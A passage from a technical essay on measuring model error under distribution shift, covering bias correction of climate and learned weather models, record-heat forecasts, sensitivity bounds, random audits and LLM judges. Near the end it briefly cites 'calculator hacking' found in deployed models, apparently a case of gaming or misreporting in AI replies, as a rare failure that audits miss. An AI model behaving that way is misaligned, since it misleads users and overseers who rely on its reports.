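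This probably affected the results. Teutschbein and Seibert report that their models underestimated the difference between the two halves, most likely for this reason. Their test shows how a correction performs in unusually warm years, but it is weaker evidence of how one performs under greenhouse warming, which can change a bias in other ways. Quantile mapping widens the spread of a model's temperatures when they vary too little, which may explain some of its advantage in winter.

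Hertig and Jacobeit (2013) fitted a statistical model of daily Mediterranean rainfall to a running series of periods instead of using a single split of the data. They looked for periods in which the confidence interval for the model's error didn't overlap with the interval for its average performance. This can reveal an unstable statistical relationship, but the periods cover only past climate.

### Treating one climate model as the truth

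A pseudo-reality test treats one climate model's output as if it were the real climate, which provides "observations" of the future as well as the past. In the earlier example, the true averages of 10 and 13 degrees could come from a second model. Because that model's future output is known, a scientist can calculate that the correction leaves an error of 0.6 degrees.

Maraun did this in a 2012 study with four regional models of Europe, measuring the bias over 1970–1999 and testing the correction on 2070–2099. All four took the large-scale weather from the same global model, so any differences between them came from the regional models. He compared all six pairs of models. On average the biases were fairly stable, and correcting them improved the future simulations in many regions and in every season. The table lists the main exceptions.

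| Variable | Region | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter temperature | Alps, Barents Sea, White Sea, Gulf of Bothnia | Large errors remained, and correction sometimes increased them | Models differ in how the reflectivity of snow and ice changes |
| Summer temperature | Southern France, Spain, Portugal | Large errors remained | Models differ in how clouds and soil moisture change |
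| Summer temperature | Central Europe | Correction sometimes increased the error | Same as above |
| Summer precipitation | Mediterranean, North Africa | Correction increased the error in the worst cases | Rain is too rare to estimate the bias well |

The temperature errors come from real changes in bias. If a model loses too much snow as the Alps warm, the darker ground absorbs more sunlight and the model becomes increasingly too warm. For precipitation, however, the true bias may not have changed. In a dry region, a few local storms can determine the average of 30 summers, so the measured bias is partly due to chance. Maraun therefore recommends estimating the bias over larger areas.

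The test can show that a correction is unreliable more easily than it can show that one is reliable. If models disagree about the future, at least some of them must be wrong about the real climate, but models that agree may all share the same mistake, as LLM judges can. The study also used a single global model, so it excluded that model's own errors, which a real projection would contain. It covered only seasonal averages, so Maraun says that extremes need a separate test.

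### Learned weather models in a warmer climate

The evidence so far concerns physical models, which calculate the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and water. Newer models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather, and their forecasts can have an additional bias, a drift towards the climate of those decades.

*Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) tested three such networks: AIFS from the European weather centre ECMWF, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Pangu-Weather from Huawei. All three were trained mainly on weather from 1979 to 2018. The researchers ran ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 degrees colder than 2023, and the simulated year was about 1.5 degrees warmer.

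The forecasts were still skilful in the warmer climate, with typical errors similar to those for 2023, but their average temperature drifted. The table gives the approximate global bias after ten days, in degrees. The last column gives the bias that would remain in 2049 after subtracting the 2023 bias, a correction that Rackow and colleagues did not make.

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 | 2049, corrected |
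|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | $+0.3$ | 0 | $-0.4$ | $-0.4$ |
| GraphCast | $+0.3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | $-0.3$ | $-0.3$ | $-0.7$ | $-0.4$ |

AIFS was too warm in the colder climate and too cold in the warmer one, as one would expect if it drifted towards its training data. One could not predict this from a bias measured in 2023. For Pangu-Weather, a constant correction would remove all of the bias in 1955 but less than half of it in 2049. GraphCast's zero bias is also misleading, because it was too cold over land and too warm over the tropical oceans, and these errors cancelled out.

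All three networks cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, where the simulated 2049 had lost sea ice. The networks had no information about sea ice, so they predicted temperatures typical of a sea with more of it. Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *CAMulator*, report a similar problem with a network that imitates a physical model of the atmosphere. When they gave it sea temperatures beyond its training range, it became too cold at high latitudes, especially in the northern winter. They think this is probably because it lacks land and sea ice that respond to the atmosphere. Giving networks information about sea ice might help more than subtracting a fixed bias.

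The 2049 test is itself a pseudo-reality test, since a physical model supplied the "truth". It shows that the networks depart from that physical model in a warmer climate, but not that the physical model is right. It covers only one simulated year and the 2024 versions of the networks.

### Using the seasons as a stand-in for warming

In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) test networks on the change of seasons, which has already happened many times. They train a network on one season and test it on the others. This divides the data by the calendar rather than by sorting years by temperature, so it avoids the referee's problem.

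Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they compare each network with one trained on the test season. If $L(f_i,X_j)$ is the error on season $j$ of a network trained on season $i$, the relative error is

$$e_r(i,j)=\frac{L(f_i,X_j)}{L(f_j,X_j)}.$$

For example, if a network trained on winter data has an error of 3 on summer data and one trained on summer data has an error of 2, the winter network's relative error is 1.5. In total, 336 networks were trained to imitate small-scale processes, such as clouds, within a physical climate model. The relative error tended to rise with the difference between the seasons, in every region and for every type of network. Exceptions included networks that did better on another season than a network trained on that season.

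They also checked whether the seasonal test predicts how well networks perform across decades. They trained up to 200 networks to estimate monthly rainfall, once on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that did better across seasons also did significantly better across the decades. In the fourth, the climate had changed too little to rank the networks reliably. The seasonal test can therefore help choose between networks, but it doesn't give the size of the future error.

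One experiment compared physical and learned models at predicting radiation at the Earth's surface after training on June to August. A simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy in other seasons, but it was also the least accurate in the training season. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies was more robust than the other networks, and it was more accurate than the formula in the training season. Physical structure therefore seems to help a model carry over to new conditions, though a model can also lose little accuracy because it was never very accurate.

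Learned models can also be tested on past climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) applies a learned ocean model to a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. Earth's orbit was different then, which shifted atmospheric patterns but changed average conditions only modestly. Future warming could change ocean temperature and salinity much more, so success on the mid-Holocene would be limited evidence that the model will be accurate in a warmer climate.

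### Record-breaking heat

Researchers can use record-breaking weather to test whether a model can predict values outside the range of its training data, without waiting for a warmer climate. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's physical forecast beat learned models on such events. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, especially for heat.

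In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the comparison by Zhang and colleagues was unfair. The networks tested give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 36 and 40 degrees are equally likely, such a network should predict 38, which is 2 degrees too low whenever a record of 40 occurs. The physical model forecasts one possible course of the weather, so its forecast sometimes reaches 40.

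Wessel and colleagues therefore compared forecasts that consist of many runs. They used two learned models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physical model, on temperatures over land in 2022. They also tested a statistical correction of the physical forecasts, fitted separately for each place on data from 2018 and 2019. If the runs have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

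$$\mu=a+bm+\text{a seasonal term},\qquad \sigma^2=\gamma+\delta s^2.$$

This corrects the average and widens the forecast if the runs are too similar. The table shows the results, with improvements measured relative to the uncorrected physical forecast. All columns except "Records missed" are for forecasts three days ahead. A record counts as missed if it was hotter than every run.

| Forecast | Improvement, all temperatures | Improvement, records | Records missed | Observed records per predicted record |
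|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | – | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The correction made the physical forecasts better overall and much less likely to miss a record. But while the uncorrected forecasts predicted about a third too few records, the corrected ones predicted about 40% too many. The error was smaller for ordinary hot weather, above the 90th percentile, where it went from 12% too few to 12% too many. Wessel and colleagues suspect that a bell curve gives too much weight to extreme heat. The curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary days, so it can fit those well and still be wrong about records. The improvement also varied by region, and was only 2% to 3% for extreme heat in Africa.

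The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Over most of the world, the "observations" are reconstructions that combine measurements with a physical model. Two of them, ERA5 and the starting data for ECMWF's forecasts, contained about 623,000 and 796,000 local heat records for 2022, but only 317,000 were in both. The learned models were clearly better on the second dataset, on which they had trained, but not consistently better on ERA5. They were also better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though the improvements for records were smaller, at 7% to 19%. A bias correction has the same problem, because it adjusts the model towards whichever dataset supplied the "observations", including that dataset's errors.

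*Beyond the record* (2026) repeated the comparison of single forecasts and found that the results for heat and cold again depended on which dataset was treated as the truth. Three learned models had smaller errors than the physical forecast when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's starting data. For record winds, the physical forecast predicted the strength better with either dataset, so the learned models' weakness there is harder to attribute to the choice of dataset.

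Zhang and his co-author Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they expect learned models with many runs to have similar trouble extrapolating. The heat results for 2022 don't support this, but they cover only one year. In these results, a temperature counts as a record if it exceeds the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. A network may have learned from hotter weather nearby or in another month, so predicting such a record doesn't prove that it would work in a climate several degrees warmer. As a stricter test, Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the network and checking whether it can still predict them.

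## Ranges and small random audits when assumptions cannot be defended

Every method so far gives a single estimate by assuming that something stays the same between the source and target data. An analyst who has no good reason to believe any of these assumptions can either report a range of possible error rates or have people label a small random sample of the target data.

### A range for cases unlike any labelled ones

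In the sepsis clinic example, the model is wrong on 10% of the 800 familiar patients, and nobody knows its error rate on the 200 patients from the clinic. If that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the total error is between $0.8\times 10=8\%$ and $8+20=28\%$. This range contains the total error in world A (10%) and in world B (26%). Its width equals the clinic's share of the patients.

Ameur and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LLM judges. Some kinds of run may lack labelled successes or failures in the reference set, or the judge's verdicts on them may carry no information. Let $\rho$ be the share of an agent's runs that belong to such kinds, and let $\nu$ be the successes among its other runs, as a share of all runs. Then

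$$\nu\le\theta\le\nu+\rho.$$

In one of their simulated examples, $\nu$ was 44.5% and $\rho$ was 20%, so the range was 44.5% to 64.5%. The true success rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the lower end of the range, where the agent fails every run in the uncovered fifth.

Outside knowledge about the uncovered runs narrows the range. If their success rate is between $l$ and $u$, the limits become $\nu+\rho l$ and $\nu+\rho u$. In the example, if the uncovered runs are long and an evaluator is confident that the agent succeeds at 20% to 70% of them, the range shrinks to 48.5–58.5%.

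Ranges also limit what an evaluator can say about rankings. One agent is certainly better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Suppose three agents have ranges of 45–65%, 60–72% and 75–85%. The third is certainly the best, but the other two could each be second or third. A midpoint is no more likely to be right than any other value in the range, so ranking agents by their midpoints can give the wrong order. In 1,000 simulations by Ameur and colleagues, in which the centres of the ranges were 2.5 points off, the midpoints never gave the correct full order. The ranks that the ranges allowed for each agent always included its true rank.

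### Limiting how far the answers can shift

A range that allows any error rate is too wide to be useful if most of the target data are unfamiliar. The analyst can instead allow some concept shift and state a limit on its size.

Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, multiply the odds of the outcome by the same factor, $e^\eta$, for every input. If $g(x)$ is the chance of a positive answer in the source data, the chance in the target data is

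$$g_\eta(x)=\frac{e^\eta g(x)}{e^\eta g(x)+1-g(x)}.$$

When $\eta=0$, there is no concept shift. For any other value, the analyst recomputes the expected loss with $g_\eta$ in place of $g$ and averages it over the target inputs.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients, each with a 60% risk of sepsis, and clears the other 800, each with a 5% risk. Without concept shift, we expect 80 false alarms and 40 missed cases, an error rate of 12.0%. If the odds of sepsis double for everyone, the risks rise to 75% and 9.5%. False alarms fall to 50 and missed cases rise to 76, so the error rate is 12.6%. If the odds halve instead, the error rate is 13.5%. The error rate changes little in this example because a shift shared by all patients makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more frequent.

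Unlabelled data can't determine $\eta$, but users often have some idea of how common the outcome is. In the example, halving the odds implies that 10.6% of patients have sepsis, and doubling them implies 22.6%. If regional statistics suggest a share between those figures, a factor of two in either direction is a reasonable limit. Doubling the odds ($e^\eta=2$) also means that sepsis doubles the odds that a patient with a given record belongs to the target data, as could happen if doctors refer the patients they are worried about.

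Assuming the same factor for everyone is convenient but optimistic. Suppose the odds can double for some patients and halve for others. In the worst case, they halve for all flagged patients and double for all cleared ones, which gives 114 false alarms and 76 missed cases, an error rate of 19.0%. The error rate can then range from 7.1% to 19.0%, compared with 11.9% to 13.5% under a common factor.

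*Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) allows the shift to differ between patients in this way. It considers a hospital that must choose between its existing model and a new candidate before it knows which of its own patients will survive. It groups patients by the two models' predictions and assumes that the log-odds of survival in each group differ from those in the source data by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.2$, the odds can be 0.82 to 1.22 times as high as in the source data.

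They compare the models by their Brier scores, where lower is better. If the existing model predicts survival with probability $q_0$, the candidate with $q_1$, and the true chance is $m$, the expected difference for a patient is

$$(q_1^2-q_0^2)-2(q_1-q_0)\,m.$$

Suppose the existing model gives a group of patients a 70% chance of survival, the candidate gives them 80%, and 80% of such patients survived in the source data. With $\gamma=0.2$, their true chance of survival is between 76.6% and 83.0%. The candidate's Brier score is then lower by between 0.003 and 0.016, so the candidate is better throughout the range.

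Calculating a separate range for each model and subtracting one from the other makes the range for the difference five times as wide. The existing model's score is between 0.158 and 0.184 and the candidate's is between 0.142 and 0.180, so the difference would be between $-0.042$ and $+0.022$, which does not settle which model to choose. The range is wider because its ends combine a high survival rate for one model with a low rate for the other, although both models make predictions about the same patients.

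Choi and colleagues tested both calculations in simulations where the existing model was better. They also allowed for sampling error and for source patients who left the study before the outcome was known. With $\gamma=0.2$, the direct range correctly favoured the existing model in 25% to 84% of simulation runs, depending on the number of patients and how many left early. Separate ranges did so in 7% to 20%. The direct range favoured the wrong model in at most 0.1% of runs and was otherwise inconclusive. However, when 70% of the source patients left early, the intervals were too narrow, with coverage of 79% to 86% instead of 95%.

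They also applied the method to real cancer patients in three settings (another hospital, a later period and a later trial), with 100 random splits of the data for each. The direct range favoured the candidate in 29%, 11% and 8% of splits in which the separate ranges gave no verdict. No verdict contradicted the target patients' actual outcomes. But the splits reuse the same patients, so they are far from 300 independent tests. The team also revised its predictors after seeing some target outcomes, but reports that this changed none of the decisions it checked.

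The weak point of all these calculations is the limit on $\gamma$. In world B of the clinic example, the risk of sepsis rises from 10% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81 and corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 4.4. A range based on a limit of 0.2 would exclude the true value by a wide margin.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on LLMs that stand in for consumers in market research, suggests basing the limit on the measured change in the inputs, or covariate shift. It cites evidence from Jin and colleagues that concept shift is typically no larger than covariate shift. This is better than choosing an arbitrary number, but the limit could be too low in unusual cases. A more cautious approach is to raise the limit until the conclusion changes and report that value, so that readers can decide whether a shift of that size is plausible.

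### Correcting a prediction with random labels

If people can label even a small part of the target data, the analyst no longer has to guess how far the answers have shifted. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, as few as 16 labels from the new task made a judge's recalibration safer.

The labels are most useful in combination with a predictor. Let $V_i$ be everything known about case $i$ without a label, including any judge's verdict, and let $\hat m(V_i)$ be a prediction of the correct answer $Y_i$. The auditor chooses a probability $\varphi(V_i)$ of labelling each case and draws the cases at random. $R_i$ is 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the rest. The estimate is

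$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\hat m(V_i)+\frac{R_i}{\varphi(V_i)}\left(Y_i-\hat m(V_i)\right)\right].$$

Statisticians call this augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW). A labeled case that had a 10% chance of getting a label has a weight of 10, because it represents ten similar cases.

The estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is useless. $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $\varphi(V_i)$, so $R_i/\varphi(V_i)$ is 1 on average. The average of each term is therefore

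$$\hat m(V_i)+\left(Y_i-\hat m(V_i)\right)=Y_i.$$

The prediction cancels out. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator for source data, which requires the analyst to estimate the chance that a case had a label and to assume that nothing else affected it. The auditor needs neither step because she set that chance herself.

For example, an agent might succeed in 60% of its 1,000 runs, half of which are long. A predictor based on old error rates predicts success in 60% of the short runs but only 26% of the long ones, or 43% overall. The auditor labels 10% of the short runs and 20% of the long ones. Apart from chance variation, the 50 labelled short runs contain as many successes as predicted. The 100 labelled long runs contain about 60 successes instead of 26. Each labelled long run represents five long runs, so the correction adds $34\times 5=170$ successes, or 17 points, which raises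 the estimate from 43% to 60%.

A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier. The standard error in this example is about 4.5 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points from averaging 150 randomly chosen labels without a predictor. A predictor that distinguished successful long runs from failed ones would give a smaller standard error.

Analysts often train the predictor on the same labels they use for the correction. A flexible predictor could then memorise the labelled answers, which would make the residuals zero and remove the correction. Cross-fitting prevents this by dividing the cases into several parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others, so no case's label affects its own prediction.

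In Ameur and colleagues' simulation with 48 kinds of run, this estimator was off by about 2 points when it had labels for a random 12% of the target runs. Correcting each kind separately with old labels was off by 7.7 to 18.8 points. A modest random sample of labels from the target runs can therefore be more useful than many labels from other runs. Ameur and colleagues don't report the number of target runs, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

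The auditor can also give some cases a higher chance of being labelled than others. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when that chance is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)}$, provided that $\hat m$ is accurate. A run with a 50% predicted chance of success should be about 2.3 times as likely to get a label as one with a 95% chance. But in Ameur and colleagues' simulation, labelling every run with equal probability gave a variance only 7.7% above the optimum. An adaptive scheme that learned where to label had almost no advantage with 20,000 runs, though it cut the excess to 1.8% with 500,000. Most evaluators can probably use equal probabilities. If they don't, every case still needs some chance of getting a label, because the audit can't correct mistakes in a group that it never samples.

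The usual standard errors also require independent cases. Coding tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, so ten tasks from one project contain less information than ten unrelated tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 projects with ten tasks each. Tests that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as a unit reduced that rate to 3.5%.

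### Checking the results repeatedly

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. An evaluator who checks it after every new label and stops once it seems decisive has many chances to be misled. In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 runs each, Ameur and colleagues recalculated the interval after every run, and it contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true rate, with a probability of at least 95%. One way to construct it is to bet against each candidate rate $\theta$. Let $W_i(\theta)$ be the $i$-th term of the audited estimate minus $\theta$, which averages zero if $\theta$ is correct. Start with a stake of 1 and multiply it after each run:

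$$E_t(\theta)=\prod_{i\le t}\left(1+\lambda W_i(\theta)\right).$$

If $\theta$ is the true rate, the stake stays at 1 on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator therefore rules out every candidate rate whose stake reaches 20, however often she checks the stakes.

For example, suppose people label every run, and the candidate rate is 30%. With $\lambda=0.5$, a success multiplies the stake by 1.35 and a failure by 0.85. If the true rate is 30%, the average factor is $0.3\times 1.35+0.7\times 0.85=1$. If the true rate is 60%, the stake typically passes 20 after about 26 runs. The full method averages bets of several sizes in both directions, because nobody knows in advance whether a candidate is too high or too low.

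In 99.5% of the simulated audits, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every look, but after the last run it was wider on average than the ordinary interval. It also requires that the agent stay unchanged and the tasks be drawn independently. If a developer updates the agent halfway through, there is no single success rate for the sequence to contain.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests for an increase in the running risk, the average error over all cases so far. This average is meaningful even if the error varies over time, but it changes slowly. If a model has an error rate of 10% on 1,000 cases and 26% on the next 200, its running risk is only 12.7%. A team that expects sudden changes should probably also calculate the error over recent cases alone.

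### Using source data to get more from each label

Source labels are still useful in an audit because they can train the predictor. Mistakes the predictor carries over from the source data make the audited estimate noisier but don't bias it.

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, reduce this noise by adapting the predictor to the target data. They start from a source-trained model $f_S$ and use the target labels to learn a simple correction $\Delta$, for example a linear function of a few inputs that predicts the model's residuals. Cross-fitting lets them use every label both to learn the correction and to remove bias from the estimate. They need only the trained model, not the source records, so the method also works with a model from an outside supplier.

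A correction learned from few labels may be bad, so they give the original model and the correction separate weights:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda_S\left(\bar f_U-\bar f_L\right)+\lambda_\Delta\left(\bar\Delta_U-\bar\Delta_L\right).$$

$\bar Y$ is the average of the target labels, and $U$ and $L$ mark averages over unlabelled and labelled target cases. With both weights at zero, the estimate is the average label. Setting only $\lambda_\Delta$ to zero gives the tuned difference estimator. Because both are special cases of the method, using the best pair of weights does no worse than either in large samples.

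The table gives the mean squared error relative to using the labels alone, which would be 1.00.

| Quantity estimated | Target labels | Original model, tuned | Adapted model, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals, a year later | 100 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 200 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Average income | 200 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Share of tumour images, new hospitals | 100 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
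| Speech recognition errors, Yoruba accents | 500 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot Arena ratings | 500 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MT-Bench ratings of chatbots | 500 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The bicycle model shows why a biased predictor can be useful. It was trained on 2011 data and predicted an average of 150 rentals an hour for 2012, when the true figure was 235. But its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with actual demand, so they separated busy hours from quiet ones, and the labels could correct the average. With the adapted model, 100 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 720 labels would have given without a model.

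The gains for chatbot ratings were small, and adaptation added little or nothing to simple tuning. The judge on Chatbot Arena was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, so better judges might help more. The calculations for ranking 20 chatbots also became unstable with few labels, and the tuned methods matched or beat using the labels alone only with 500 labels or more. The guarantee of no harm applies to large samples, so it may not hold for small audits.

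### When a judge saves labels

A team that can collect $m$ human labels could ignore the judge and average the labels. The judge is worth using only if it makes the estimate more precise than the average alone.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition for the inverted error rates. Suppose the judge grades an unlimited number of answers and the reference set is a large random sample of the target data. Inversion then has a lower variance than the average label if

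$$\theta(1-\theta)\ge\frac{(1-\theta)\,q_0(1-q_0)+\theta\,q_1(1-q_1)}{J^2}.$$

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and half of the answers are right, this gives the earlier threshold of $J\ge 0.71$, so the judge must be right at least 85.4% of the time. This is the most favourable case. If 90% of the answers are right, the judge must be right 92.9% of the time. None of their judges on Chatbot Arena met the condition at any true rate.

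The threshold is specific to inversion. The tuned difference estimator can set the judge's weight to zero, so in large samples it is never worse than the average label. The variance formula from Chen, Lu and colleagues implies that, with unlimited judged answers, the share of labels it saves is the squared correlation between the verdicts and the correct answers:

$$r^2=\frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

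The table shows how many labels each method needs to match the precision of 100 labels without a judge, assuming half the answers are right and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong ones.

| Judge's accuracy | Inverted error rates | Tuned difference estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 525 | 84 |
| 80% | 178 | 64 |
| 85.4% | 100 | 50 |
| 90% | 56 | 36 |
| 95% | 23 | 19 |

A judge can save far fewer labels than its accuracy suggests. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena, GPT-5.2 had an estimated $J$ of 0.46 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which by the formula would save about 22% of the labels. When it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B, its estimated $J$ was 0.14, which would save about 2%. These figures are rough because each $J$ comes from fewer than 50 labels.

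The formula also implies a limit on how many labels a judge can save when evaluating the strongest models, where the judge may be no better than the model it grades. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the judge answers each question itself and passes the answers that match its own. Its verdict is then wrong exactly when its own answer is wrong. If the judge and the model are both right 90% of the time, the judge saves at most 44% of the labels, when they never make a mistake on the same question. If they make mistakes independently, it saves 39%. If they make all the same mistakes, the judge passes every answer and saves no labels.

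In general, if a better-than-chance judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers, it can't save more than half of the labels. When the model's error rate is $e$ and the judge's verdicts are wrong equally often, the largest possible saving is

$$\frac{1-2e}{2(1-e)},$$

which stays below 50% however small $e$ becomes. Having the judge grade more answers doesn't change this, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number.

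### What a random audit cannot measure

A small random sample contains too few rare failures to estimate how common they are. In OpenAI's study of deployed models, "calculator hacking" occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain no cases of it about 70% of the time. If an audit of $m$ replies finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/m$. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than 10 of every 100,000 replies, auditors would have to check about 30,000 replies and find no failures.

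A classifier can help by directing the audit to suspicious replies, but only if it catches nearly all the failures. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 100,000 replies, and people check all of these and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000. Each failure found in the random sample then counts as 99, so a single one could raise the estimate from nearly 0 to 99 per 100,000.

An audit can't speed up outcomes that take time to occur. The predictions in Choi and colleagues' breast cancer tests concern five-year survival, which an audit can't confirm for a patient diagnosed last month. If a hospital used only the outcomes it already knew, deaths would be overrepresented, because a death is known when it happens but five-year survival is known only after five years. Until enough time has passed, the hospital can only rely on patients diagnosed earlier and an assumption about how much has changed since then.

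Finally, an audit measures human reviewers' judgments, which may be wrong. Ameur and colleagues treat experts' labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of difficult questions correctly, and reviewers pass 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The audit will give $0.6\times 95+0.4\times 20=65\%$, and more labels from the same reviewers will make that figure more precise without removing the error. If the analyst knows the 95% but can say only that reviewers pass between 10% and 30% of wrong answers, correcting the 65% for these error rates gives a true accuracy between 54% and 65%.
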